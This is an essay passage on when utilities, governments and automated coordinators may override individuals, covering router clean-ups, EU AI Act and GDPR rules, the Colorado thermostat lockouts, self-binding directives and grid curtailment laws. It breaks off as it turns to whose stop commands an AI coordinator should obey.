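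An operation in April 2026 came closer to the case of the infected home router. Russian military intelligence had taken over TP-Link routers in homes and small offices and was redirecting their traffic to steal passwords. According to the Justice Department, the FBI sent commands to compromised routers in the United States that restored the proper settings and shut the intruders out. It had first tested the commands on the affected models, and it did not collect the content of users' communications. Owners could undo the changes at any time with the reset button. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reported that owners did not know about the operation beforehand, but the FBI worked with internet providers to tell them afterwards.

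Most of these owners did not know their routers were infected, so they had not refused anything, and the clean-up was not an override in the usual sense. The warrant matters because officials must convince an independent judge before they act, but the judge hears only the government, so the owner does not get a hearing.

One warrant can also cover a great many devices. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, which concerned routers infected with KV Botnet software, relies on a rule that lets a single judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers across the country. Techdirt's *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely Install Software On People's Computers* reports that a warrant against another network, Qakbot, targeted all computers in the United States that were infected with Qakbot and communicating with it. That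 warrant describes a group, but a computer belongs to the group only if it is itself infected and communicating with Qakbot.

The method can also limit the damage from mistakes. In 2021 the FBI removed malware from privately owned e-mail servers by sending it a command to delete itself. The command does nothing on a clean server, so a false alarm does little harm, whereas an internet provider that disconnects a clean router always harms the router's owner. But the legal scholar James Dempsey thought that the government had "crossed a Rubicon" by entering private computers remotely, according to Lawfare.

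Canada's intelligence service obtained a similar warrant in May 2024 to neutralise two foreign-run networks of infected servers, routers, doorbells and cameras. It needed the warrant because its measures would probably have been crimes without one. Narcity's *Canada's spy service received judge's OK to target malware-infected devices* reports that the warrant lasted 120 days and that the court renewed it once for another 120. The judge found the measures necessary, reasonable and proportional, and stressed that they were aimed at devices, not people. The public learned of the ruling only in June 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) says it is still unclear whether the owners were ever told.

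An owner who never learns of a clean-up cannot complain that it broke something. US court rules require officials to make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of such a warrant, yet an unnamed FBI source quoted by Techdirt said Qakbot's victims would not be notified. Secrecy may be necessary for the few days in which the attackers could react, but there seems to be little reason for it to last for years.

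Leaving the owner in control can also make a repair temporary. The Hacker News notes that in earlier US operations, a restart or factory reset could undo the repair and let the infection return. A provider that wants a lasting result will be tempted to lock the owner out of the router's settings, which would need a much stronger justification.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets special requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include those intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. But the Act as adopted excludes this category from two of its main protections for the people a system affects.

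Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they use it. They must identify who could be harmed and how, and plan for human oversight and complaints. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in decisions that significantly affect them. Both articles explicitly exempt critical infrastructure. If a utility's high-risk AI locked a family's thermostat, the Act would not require the utility to have done the assessment or to give the family an explanation.

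Article 14, on human oversight, has no such exception. It requires that the system be designed so the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. It does not require anyone to approve each decision, except in some uses of remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match. A trained operator who monitors the system and can stop it could therefore satisfy the article without looking at any individual household.

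Some coordinators' systems may not be high-risk. The Act's preamble says components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components, which probably excludes a provider's malware detector. A program that shifts demand only to save money would also be hard to describe as a safety component.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

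Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of personal data if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

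Article 22 does not cover a relay that measures only grid frequency, because the relay uses no personal data. It also does not protect a data centre, because a company is not a natural person. A program that chooses which households' thermostats to lock does use personal data, but two warm hours may not affect healthy adults significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The effect could be significant enough for someone whose illness makes heat dangerous. Several days without an internet connection could also be significant enough.

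A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if a person clicks "approve". In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, an infection score could count as the decision if the provider's staff nearly always disconnect whoever it flags.

Where Article 22 of the GDPR applies, Article 15 also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of the decision, and Article 35 generally requires a risk assessment beforehand. A customer whom an algorithm has cut off from the internet may therefore get an explanation under the GDPR that the AI Act does not provide.

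## Consent given in advance

When a customer objects to a locked thermostat, the utility can often reply that the customer agreed to this months ago in return for a discount. Such an agreement can be a strong reason to keep the lock on, but people often sign up without reading the terms, and they may change their minds or live with others who signed nothing.

### Locked out in Colorado

On 30 August 2022, with temperatures in Colorado above 90°F, Xcel Energy locked 22,000 customers out of their smart thermostats for several hours. The utility blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo and heavy air conditioning use. The customers had all joined AC Rewards, a programme that paid $100 for enrolling and $25 a year after that. They could normally turn their thermostats back down, and this was the first time in six years that they couldn't, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked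 out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. Some people reported on social media that their homes had reached 88°F.

Tony Talarico found the thermostat in his partner's home stuck at 78 or 79°F. He told Denver7 that they could usually override such adjustments, but that he had no idea the power company, Xcel, could lock the controls. Xcel's spokeswoman said that customers know about this when they enrol and can always leave the programme, according to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers' thermostats over 'energy emergency'* (2022).

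A similar complaint from August 2026, about a Colorado thermostat that would not go below 79°F, is weaker evidence because it rests on a video whose claims The Daily Dot could not verify (*Colorado Woman's Smart Thermostat Warns Her Not to Lower AC*, 2026). The woman in the video accepts that the programme is voluntary but says opting out should be easier for households with infants or elderly people.

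An earlier agreement justifies a lockout only if four things are true:

1. The customer knew what they were agreeing to.
2. The terms covered this event.
3. The agreement still binds a customer who has changed their mind.
4. Nothing has happened since that makes it dangerous to keep to the agreement.

### What customers knew and what they signed

In 2019 Xcel Energy sent South Dakota regulators the terms it was using in Minnesota, which may have differed from Colorado's. *Program Terms for Minnesota Residential Customers* let people opt out of "most" events, but not mandatory ones. Xcel could call a mandatory event only when the grid's reliability coordinator declared a level two alert, meaning that a supplier could no longer meet its customers' expected demand. This condition is clear, and it did not depend on Xcel alone. But the terms set no maximum temperature or duration for a mandatory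 event, and Xcel could change them at any time. It promised 30 days' notice by e-mail of changes to the payments, but customers had to check a website or phone the company to find out about most other changes.

Customers may also have seen advertising that contradicted the terms. In August 2026 EnergyHub, a company that enrols customers for Xcel, was still telling people in Colorado and four other states that they could "opt out of any event, any time". Google tells Xcel customers with its Nest thermostats that they will always remain in control, though it also mentions "critical" events when the grid is in serious need. Someone who relied on EnergyHub's promise agreed only to adjustments they could refuse, even if the terms allowed a lockout.

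Many customers misunderstood even ordinary events. Xcel Energy's *60-Day Notice* (2022) includes an evaluation of the Colorado programme by the consultancy Guidehouse, which surveyed 54 people who had recently enrolled. Only about 10% expected events at the hours given on the website, and more than half expected a change of two or three degrees rather than the actual four. Many expected an e-mail before each event because the website offered one, but Xcel sent none in 2020.

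People who were wrong about events that happened 15 times that summer probably knew even less about an emergency lock, which had never happened. They had also always been able to turn the thermostat back, which gave them reason to think they always would be. A utility could correct this by running a ten-minute practice lock on a mild evening each spring, so that anyone who disliked it could leave the program before summer.

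Xcel could have learned this from Baltimore. During a heatwave in July 2011, Baltimore Gas and Electric (BGE) turned off the air conditioning of about 70,000 customers from 11:30 am until late that night, according to the Associated Press' *BGE Sorry For Long AC Shutoffs During Heat Wave* (2011). The customers had joined a voluntary programme, and a spokeswoman for the state regulator said the regulator didn't believe BGE had done anything wrong. But in CBS News' *Md. To Review BGE Energy-Saving Program Complaints*, BGE admitted it needed to do more to make sure customers knew what they had signed up for. BGE's *Glossary* now states plainly that customers can't override an emergency event or leave the programme during one.

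### Directives that bind a later self

Psychiatry has a more careful form of advance consent. Some people with bipolar disorder or psychosis want treatment when they are well but refuse it when they become ill. A *self-binding directive* lets them consent in advance to compulsory treatment in a future crisis. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who wanted to hear the Sirens' deadly song and told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged for release. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the patient and a member of the treatment team both sign the directive, and that the patient cannot revoke it during the kind of crisis it covers.

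The Netherlands has recognised these directives in law since 2008 and revised the rules in 2020. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) describes the conditions, which are much stricter than those in Xcel's Minnesota terms.

| Condition | Dutch directive | Xcel's Minnesota terms |
|---|---|---|
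| Capacity when signing | Requires an assessment | Customer ticks a box online |
| Trigger | Criteria that the patient sets | A level two grid alert |
| Limits | Kind of treatment, its duration and an expiry date for the directive | No maximum temperature or duration for a mandatory event |
| Review | A judge must authorise treatment, and a second, independent psychiatrist takes part | No review of the individual household |
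| Revocation | Same conditions as for signing, including capacity | No penalty after a year for most customers |

A court hearing for every thermostat would be excessive, but a utility could easily copy the limits and the expiry date, for example by capping the room temperature and asking customers to renew their consent each spring.

Consent does not remove the need for other safeguards. Dutch law normally permits compulsory care only if it is effective, proportionate and the only way to remove serious harm, according to Dwang in de zorg's *What is the Compulsory Mental Healthcare Act?*. An advance directive can allow treatment to begin before the patient meets the usual standard of harm, but a judge still has to authorise it. By analogy, a utility might be allowed to lock thermostats earlier in a shortage for people who had agreed to this in advance than for anyone else, but it would still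 have to show that the lock was worthwhile.

People who have used the directives tend to like them. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with seven Dutch patients who had one, 13 professionals and a policy expert. The interviewees said that the directives gave patients more control and helped them get treatment sooner. For some patients, just having a directive brought enough peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily. But the researchers found the patients through their clinicians, so they may have missed people who regretted signing. Few Dutch patients have completed a directive, partly because the legal procedure is long and complicated.

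van Melle and colleagues also cite a survey of 932 people with bipolar disorder, 69% of whom wanted a self-binding clause in their own advance directive. As for results, *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* reports two meta-analyses in which advance planning reduced involuntary commitments by about a quarter. That is better than community treatment orders have managed. But the analyses covered advance directives in general, so they show that planning ahead helps, not that binding people does.

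### Promises and changes of mind

The case for a self-binding directive depends on the patient's judgment being worse during the crisis than when they signed. This is hard to establish even in psychiatry. According to *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, the main concern is how to be sure that a patient's capacity is really impaired when doctors act early. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* opposes such contracts for a group of patients who are probably competent when they refuse.

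A customer who wants a cooler bedroom at five in the afternoon is usually as competent as they were on the day they enrolled. They are also better informed, because they now know how hot it is and who is at home. The use of advance consent in psychiatry is therefore no reason for a utility to prefer the customer's earlier judgment to their present one.

The utility also argues that the customer made a promise and took money for it. Promises would be of little use if they stopped binding people who changed their minds. But a promise doesn't usually entitle anyone to use force. If a friend who promised to help you move house backs out, you can complain, but you can't drag them to your flat. A lockout forces the customer to carry out the contract, whereas English and American courts tend to make people who break a contract pay damages instead.

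The reply is that damages come too late for a grid. Participants who leave only when the utility calls on them defeat the scheme, because it pays them all year for help on a few evenings. South Dakota's regulators raised this problem in Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019), asking why customers should get a rebate if they could opt out. Xcel answered that it would track opt-outs and could change the terms for customers who abused the option, or remove those customers from the programme. When the regulators then asked whether everyone could opt out at once, Xcel replied in *Data Request No. 2-5* (2019) that nobody could opt out of a mandatory event.

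BGE said that it cut peak demand by more than 600 megawatts during the Baltimore event and helped to avoid rolling blackouts (Associated Press, 2011). If participants had all left at noon, the operators would have had to find that power elsewhere within minutes or hours. So it can be fair to hold people to a clear promise until the emergency ends. Stopping them from leaving afterwards would be unfair, and there is little need to, since only 2,500 of BGE's 350,000 participants (less than 1%) withdrew in the first few days.

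A utility also doesn't need the same promise from everyone. Suppose 22,000 homes can each save one kilowatt. For a higher payment, 6,000 of them accept a lock, while the other 16,000 keep the right to refuse. The utility saves 18,800 kW if a fifth of those 16,000 refuse, and 6,000 kW if they all do. Customers who knowingly chose a firm commitment over a weaker one have much less reason to complain when the utility holds them to it.

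### When keeping the agreement becomes dangerous

Even someone who firmly promised in spring to spend a few warm evenings at home did not agree to risk heatstroke. A person whose doctor finds a heart condition in July could not have registered it for a medical exemption in April, so customers need a way to opt out on the day itself.

The reports of 88°F in Colorado are hard to interpret. An air conditioner set to 79°F should keep a home close to that temperature if it is powerful enough. Some of these homes may have had weak air conditioning, in which case unlocking the thermostat would not have helped, while others may have had higher settings. The utility should limit the room temperature as well as the thermostat setting. Guidehouse advised Xcel to consider a temperature threshold in September 2021, almost a year before the lockout, if the programme didn't already have one. For example,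 a thermostat could unlock itself when the room reaches 82°F, without anyone having to call.

### People who never signed

AC Rewards households in Colorado typically had about three people, so the lockout affected around 66,000 people. If one person in each home had enrolled, the other 44,000 had not agreed to the program. The Minnesota terms also required the customer to make a reasonable attempt to restrict other people's access to the thermostat.

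People who share a home have to accept some of each other's decisions. An adult son can probably put up with 79°F for an evening because his mother enrolled the house, but she can't consent on his behalf to a serious risk to his health. Parents can consent for young children, but only in the child's interests, and $25 a year would not justify leaving a baby in a dangerously hot bedroom. The utility could let anyone in the home unlock the thermostat if they were in danger. If the reason they gave turned out to be false, the utility could ask for money back, but only from the person who signed.

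Tenants are worse off if their landlord enrols the thermostat, since the landlord may receive the credit while the tenant has to live in a hotter home. Xcel's Minnesota programme avoids many such cases by excluding people in apartments, condominiums and mobile homes, according to EnergyHub's *Program FAQs*. In Colorado, 97% of the participants surveyed owned their homes. That still leaves some rented houses, so a utility should cancel the enrolment whenever someone new moves in and ask for that person's consent.

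### Default enrolment and the need for money

Guidehouse found that certain utilities' online shops enrolled people who bought a smart thermostat unless they unticked a box, and it listed this among the features that make enrolment easy. Default enrolment may be acceptable for a programme that people can refuse at any time, because someone who enrolled by mistake can turn the thermostat back. It isn't enough for a lockout, because failing to untick a box is poor evidence that a customer knew about the lock, let alone agreed to it. Under the GDPR, a pre-ticked box does not count as consent.

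People who enrol because they need the money have at least made a choice. Need alone doesn't make their consent worthless, since most people take jobs for the same reason, and excluding poor households would only deprive them of the credit. But a household that can't afford to lose $100 may accept a risk that a richer one would refuse, and its home may also be badly insulated. Such households probably weren't typical in Colorado, where participants' household income was around $125,000 a year.

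A household's need for money matters more when it wants to leave. Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 1-24* (2019) says that customers who left within 12 months would lose their $75 joining credit. Minnesota customers who had accepted a free thermostat could also have to pay for the device and its installation if they left within two years. A wealthy household can afford these charges, but one that has already spent the credit may feel unable to leave. Monthly payments, such as the $10 that BGE credits to some customers from May to September, would largely avoid this problem, because a household that left in July would lose only the remaining payments.

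## Authority over people who never agreed

A household that never joined a utility's programme has made no promise that the utility can hold it to. The utility may still know better than the household how to share out the evening's power, since it can see the whole grid, but knowing better doesn't give it authority over the household. The philosopher David Estlund's reply to such claims of authority is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor who knows that you should give up smoking, for example, can't confiscate your cigarettes.

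### Reasons people already have

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that knowing better can help justify authority. Under his *normal justification thesis*, a party normally has legitimate authority over someone who would act better on the reasons they already have by following that party's directives than by judging for themselves. The directive then replaces the person's own weighing of those reasons, because someone who reconsiders every instruction and follows only the ones they agree with gets little benefit from the authority's better judgment.

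The thesis works well when people mainly need to coordinate. Suppose two neighbours each need four hours to charge a car between eleven at night and seven in the morning, and their street's transformer can carry only one charger at a time. Either order would suit them both, but if each chooses alone, both may start at eleven and cut off the street's power. If a coordinator tells one to start at eleven and the other at three, each has a good reason to obey. This is true even if the coordinator's algorithm is simple, as long as each neighbour expects the other to follow it. A rival app with a better algorithm but no users would give neither of them a reason to wait until three.

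Pigou's two roads are a harder case for Raz's thesis. At the system optimum, a driver sent to the wide road follows their own reasons better by obeying only if they already had a reason to give up thirty minutes for strangers, and the thesis can't provide that reason. It is easier to find if drivers take turns, because everyone then gains.

A common objection is that the thesis would give authority to any sufficiently accurate machine. Stephen Darwall imagines an investment expert whose instructions would help you save for retirement better than your own judgment would. You would be wise to follow them, but the expert has no right to your obedience. Software that gave the best advice on how to eat, sleep and spend your money would have no such right either.

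Raz had partial replies. He thought that in some matters deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly, which would rule out a machine that chose people's spouses. He also thought that authority varies from person to person. The government may have no authority over how someone navigates a river they have lived beside all their life. Likewise, a coordinator could have authority over when a car charges but not over how warm a baby's bedroom may get, because the parents can judge that better.

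Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points to another limit. On Raz's account, people don't need to understand an authority's reasoning, but they do need to be able to assess its track record. A utility could make that possible by publishing each forecast next to the load it later measured. If it predicted a shortage on ten evenings and reserves were ample on eight, households would have good reason to trust the next warning less.

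Even with these limits, the thesis shows at most that a household should follow the coordinator, not that anyone may force the household to do so.

### Doing a fair share

H. L. A. Hart proposed a different basis for obligation in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). When people restrict their liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise, those who benefit owe them similar restraint. In 1964 John Rawls developed this into a duty of fair play, which people owe to the other participants when they have accepted the benefits of a just scheme that depends on nearly everyone cooperating. A household that ignores an appeal during a shortage would therefore wrong the neighbours who turned their cooling down, and the utility could at most act on those neighbours' behalf.

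Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) attacks the argument. He imagines that your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day each, playing records and telling stories. You have sometimes enjoyed listening at your window. Nozick denies that you must give up a day when your turn comes. Otherwise, any group could put people in its debt by giving them things they never asked for.

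A. John Simmons replied in 1979 that Nozick's listener merely received the benefits, while fair play applies to people who accept them willingly and knowingly. George Klosko goes further. He thinks people can owe a share even for benefits they didn't seek, as long as the benefits are indispensable, worth the burden of providing them and fairly distributed. Clean water and protection from epidemics are indispensable in a way that the records Nozick's listener heard are not.

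Electricity seems to pass both tests, because households ask for a connection and can hardly live without one. But Simmons noticed that citizens often regard public services as something they have bought with their taxes, and electricity customers have an even better case for this view because they pay a bill every month. A household could say that it has already contributed its share in money, and that nothing in the contract required it to sit in a hot room.

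Whether a household that refuses to cooperate takes advantage of its neighbours depends on whether they were paid. If the utility gave them $25 a year for their restraint, they sold a service, and a household that declined to sell the same service hasn't taken advantage of them. If they responded to a public appeal without pay, the household benefits from their uncompensated sacrifice. Fair play therefore supports compulsion best where cooperation is unpaid, as it is when router owners clean up infections that mostly harm strangers. It does little to justify a utility overriding people who stayed out of a paid programme.

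### Who gets to choose the trade-offs

Someone has to decide how many minutes of delay a traffic system may impose to protect a dialysis patient, or how much heat a family should put up with to make a blackout less likely. Better forecasts won't settle these questions, because people who agree about all the facts may still disagree about the answers. This is the main reason to think authority over a shared system should come from a democratic process. Thomas Christiano argues that institutions must treat people as equals in ways they can recognise. If an engineer sets the limits on delay or heat in a formula, holdouts have no say in them, but a vote gives holdouts the same say as everyone else, even if they lose.

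Voting may also produce better rules. Hélène Landemore argues that groups whose members think differently can outperform individual experts. Engineers who choose a temperature limit may not know, for example, that ground-floor tenants keep their windows shut at night for fear of burglars.

A majority can still treat a minority badly. People who depend on medical equipment will lose every vote in which other residents consider only their own comfort, so they need rights that a vote can't remove. Many people a coordinator affects can't vote, including children, foreign residents and anyone whose power comes across a border.

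The philosopher Seth Lazar has applied these ideas to computing. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2025), he describes how people increasingly deal with one another through software, which shapes what they can do to and for one another. A coordinator fits this description, since my charger affects yours through the program that schedules them both. Lazar holds that such power needs a justification for what it is used to do, how it is used and who holds it. An accurate allocation helps justify what the coordinator does, but not how its power is used or who holds it. He has also argued that the powerful must be able to explain their decisions to the whole political community, as well as to the person affected, because citizens need to understand those decisions to authorise or correct them.

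Philip Pettit thinks people are unfree whenever someone is able to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never does. By this standard, a utility with a secret ability to lock every thermostat in the city would dominate its customers even if it never locked one. Publishing strict conditions for using that ability reduces the problem, and so does building devices that enforce those conditions.

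Rost asks whether these theories would still hold for an AI far more capable than the people it governs. Legislatures already delegate power to central banks and regulators, but they can monitor those bodies and take the power back. The safeguards on a superintelligent system might all fail together, because courts, legislators and citizens would depend on the same ability to check what it was doing. Today's coordinators are far less powerful, but a smaller version of the problem can arise on a grid. If the only evidence of a shortage is the coordinator's own log, the regulator, the judge and the household all have to trust that log. A second set of meters, run by somebody else, would let them check it.

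### What three governments have authorised

Lawmakers have already given grid operators power over people who never agreed to it. The table compares rules for home devices in Germany, rooftop solar in the Australian state of Victoria, and data centres and other large users in Texas.

| | Germany | Victoria | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | New heat pumps, air conditioners, car chargers and batteries above 4.2 kW | New solar systems and most replacements | Most large users connected after 2025 |
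| Trigger | Measured danger to the local network | Too little demand to keep the grid stable | Grid emergency |
| Limit | At least 4.2 kW stays available | Exports stop before generation does, and the home keeps its supply | May cover the user's whole load |
| Who decides | Local network operator | National market operator, through the local network company | ERCOT, through the local utility |
| User receives | Lower network fees and a guaranteed connection | No payment | No payment for emergency cuts, but a separate paid programme exists |

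In Germany, parliament rewrote the energy law in 2022 so that the federal regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, could oblige customers to sign agreements that allow remote control in return for lower fees. Customers who must sign by law have hardly consented, and the regulator could have left participation voluntary. Its decision, *Beschluss BK6-22-300* (2023), explains that it made participation mandatory because some network operators had begun to hold back new connections in case too many chargers overloaded a street's supply. Under the rules in force since January 2024, operators can no longer refuse a heat pump or charger on those grounds, because they can reduce its power in an emergency.

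Operators may do so only as a last resort and for no longer than necessary. A car that needs 30 kWh takes under three hours to charge at 11 kW and about seven at the guaranteed 4.2 kW, so its owner will usually still be able to drive to work. The German Energy Agency (dena) explains that the rules exclude electric heaters that store no heat because turning them down would make people uncomfortable almost at once. During a transition period, operators may act on calculated forecasts of an overload. After that, they need current evidence of the network's actual condition, so even a very accurate forecast won't be enough.

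Australia has the opposite problem. On mild, sunny days, rooftop solar can leave too little demand for the large power stations that keep the grid stable. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) first warns the market, usually about a day ahead. If the risk remains, it cuts output from large generators, brings power lines back from maintenance and gets big customers to use more electricity. It has the network companies turn down people's solar panels only after taking these steps, according to AEMO's *Minimum system load*. If it couldn't turn down the panels, the only option left might be to disconnect whole neighbourhoods whose panels were feeding the grid.

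The Victorian Government's *To support more households to install solar, we need an emergency backstop* puts the expected loss for each household at less than a dollar a year. Owners who disconnect their system from the internet can still use their own solar power, but the system automatically reduces what they sell to the grid. Owners who refuse therefore lose income, and the coordinator doesn't need to send anyone to the house. The Victorian Government's *Requirements for Distributed Solar* (2025) requires network companies to test the backstop two to four times a year and lets customers complain to an ombudsman. In South Australia, new systems have needed a remote off-switch since September 2020. *SA Power Networks to test emergency solar shutdown capability across South Australia* (Heynes, 2026) reported that the network company planned to turn down solar at about 100,000 homes for under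 an hour on 25 August 2026, in a test the company called a fire drill.

Such tests are useful because a legal power may not work in practice. AEMO's *Supporting secure operation with high levels of distributed resources* (2024) found that only about 16% of the Queensland solar systems that should have had the off-switch were set up correctly. Most owners of the other systems probably never refused anything, so better installation would let the operator turn down more solar output than harsher treatment of refusers would.

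The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which passed the state senate unanimously in 2025, gives ERCOT two ways to reduce large users' demand on the grid. New customers on the high-voltage network, except critical industrial sites and gas facilities, must have equipment that lets their utility cut them off when it is cutting off others. ERCOT can also require new sites above 75 MW to switch to their own backup generators or use less power, but only after it has used nearly all the services it can buy. Under a separate programme, large users can sell ERCOT reductions in their demand, with at least 24 hours' notice.

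Data centres that share a site with an existing power plant face stricter terms. They must be able to shut down completely within 30 minutes, without payment. In July 2026 the Texas utility commission applied this rule to a planned 260 MW data centre beside a 265.5 MW wind farm that was already paired with another data centre of about the same size. The companies objected that the commission was counting the wind farm twice by making both data centres shut down. The commission replied that if only one stopped, the other would use the wind power. Even with the wind farm at full output, only 5.5 MW would reach the grid. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* describes the order, which the commission must review after three to five years.

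The companies also warned that sudden shutdowns could damage servers and destroy data. The commission treated this as a risk the companies had accepted in exchange for a faster connection. Germany and the Australian states likewise apply their rules mainly to new equipment. Germany exempts older devices whose owners never agreed to remote control, because the law let them refuse when they bought the devices. The New South Wales Government's *Emergency Backstop Mechanism*, which takes effect in stages from late 2026, also exempts existing solar systems.

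Rules for newcomers are easier to defend because people know the terms before they spend their money. The defence is stronger when they have alternatives. A company planning a data centre can build in another state, and a homeowner can manage without solar panels. A family whose boiler fails in January has less choice about replacing it, so Germany has a good reason to guarantee such households a minimum supply, even though Texas doesn't guarantee one to data centres. Australia may soon extend compulsion to large users as well. Hannam (2026), in *Data centres without sufficient firm power could be switched off*, reports a proposed rule change under which data centres could have to power down to help keep the grid stable.

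### What the coordinator owes in return

Public health ethics has a principle of *reciprocity* for people who bear a burden to protect others. In an influential 2002 article, the physician Ross Upshur argued that a society that asks people to comply with quarantine must help them do so, for example by replacing lost wages. The principle doesn't depend on whether the person consented or was to blame. If the utility locks a family out of its thermostat, the family would then be owed a cool place to go, and perhaps a battery and a fan, as well as money.

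Germany's approach is unusually generous because owners of controllable heat pumps pay lower fees even if nobody ever turns their pumps down. In Australia, households bear the small losses themselves. Repaying each household might cost more in paperwork than the dollar it lost, but larger businesses can recover more. A big battery in South Australia that AEMO directed during two events could receive up to A$37,895 for one of them, more than it had lost, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Grid security trumps battery storage economics as AEMO directs Torrens Island operations*. That payment isn't guaranteed, but households have no comparable claim.

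American constitutional law requires the government to pay for property it takes, but often lets it restrict how people use their property without compensating them. Two Supreme Court cases show how this might apply to a grid. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down cedar trees carrying a fungus that didn't harm the cedars but ruined nearby apple orchards. The state didn't have to pay for the trees, even though their owners had done nothing wrong. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), raisin growers had refused to hand over the share of their crop required by a program to keep prices stable, which was 47% in one year. The court ruled that the government had to pay for raisins it took.

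An infected router resembles the cedars, and the energy in a home battery resembles the raisins. If a public utility drains 10 kWh from a battery whose owner has refused, it takes something the owner could have used or sold. A limit on a heat pump takes nothing away physically, so American courts would be more likely to treat it as regulation. They might also find that the owner had been compensated in kind. In 1922 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes used the phrase "average reciprocity of advantage" for restrictions that burden and protect the same people, such as a rule that neighbouring mines must each leave a wall of coal standing in case the other floods. Germany's regulator similarly counts the guaranteed connection among the benefits of compulsory control.

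Having to pay the people it overrides also affects how a coordinator behaves. The utility in the earlier example could avoid locking 1,000 thermostats by enrolling 1,270 more homes for $63,500 a year. If lockouts cost it nothing, it saves that money by not enrolling those homes. If it must pay each household $15 per lockout, locking 1,000 homes on five evenings costs $75,000, so enrolling more homes is cheaper. But the payment shouldn't be much higher than what volunteers get, or people will leave the voluntary programme and wait to be overridden.

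### When a majority may bind the rest

Oil law offers a way to compel holdouts that relies partly on their neighbours' agreement. Oil flows underground, and under the traditional American rule of capture, landowners may keep whatever comes up their own wells, even if it came from beneath the farm next door. Each owner therefore has a reason to pump quickly before the others do. Their race wastes money on unnecessary wells and releases the underground pressure that pushes the oil out, so the owners recover less oil in total.

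The owners could run the field as a single unit and divide the proceeds, but any of them can hold out for a larger share. Many states therefore allow compulsory pooling, which combines small plots around a well, or compulsory unitisation, which combines a whole field. In Oklahoma, a plan for a whole field needs approval from the state commission and from the holders of 63% of the drilling rights and 63% of the royalties. Everyone else then has to join and gets a fair share of the output. Texas has never passed a general law of this kind for whole fields, though it now compels data centres. Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins (1985) found that fields run as single units produced 38% of Oklahoma's oil in 1975 and 20% of Texas's.

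A street with an overloaded transformer could copy Oklahoma's rule. If 63% of households voted to limit car charging to 4.2 kW between 5 and 9 p.m., and the regulator found the plan fair, the limit would bind the other 37% too. They would have had a vote, and the majority would be under the same limit. Oklahoma weights votes by the size of each owner's interest, which on a street would give a mansion with four chargers more say than a flat with one. One vote per household seems fairer when the plan affects people's homes.

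Compulsory pooling works well for oil because the owners mostly want money, so a fair share of the proceeds leaves a reluctant owner no worse off. It would also suit a data centre that was bargaining for a higher price, but it would do much less for someone who objected on principle, because no share of the savings would satisfy them.

### Whether a private company may hold the power

Private and semi-private bodies already hold much of this power. AEMO is a not-for-profit company whose membership is 60% government and 40% energy industry. ERCOT is a non-profit corporation. New South Wales changed the operating licence of the network company Ausgrid to give it the power to turn down solar panels, according to Ausgrid's *NSW Emergency Backstop Mechanism*.

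American courts have worried about such arrangements when the company both makes and applies the rules. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set hours and wages for their competitors, whose interests often conflicted with theirs. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it allowed a private company to help run a federal fund for telephone and internet access, because the company only made calculations and recommendations and the public agency made the final decisions. By that standard, a utility's software could work out which homes to turn down, but a public body should set the conditions and be able to change them.

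Network companies have a conflict of interest too. The German regulator says one advantage of remote control is that it can spare operators expensive and possibly inefficient cable work. That may save customers money, but it also lets a company delay an upgrade while heat pump owners put up with reduced power. A regulator could check for this by requiring every operator to publish how often it turned devices down on each street, and to explain why any street that appears year after year still has its old cable.

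People also need someone to hold responsible when a company misuses its power. In 2023 the Supreme Court of Texas decided by five votes to four that ERCOT, although organised as a private corporation, has sovereign immunity, which protects governments from many lawsuits. The court pointed to the state's close control over ERCOT, so customers can still complain to a public commission. If a thermostat manufacturer limited its customers' cooling on its own initiative, no such commission would oversee it and no legislature would have authorised it. It could rely only on its contracts, which don't bind a household that never signed one.

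## Whether the AI should obey the individual or the collective

A law that lets a coordinator lock thermostats may not settle whose orders the AI should follow when a householder tells it to stop and the utility tells it to continue. Researchers have worked for more than a decade on making an AI obey a stop button, but they have paid much less attention to who may press it.

### A stop button with one owner

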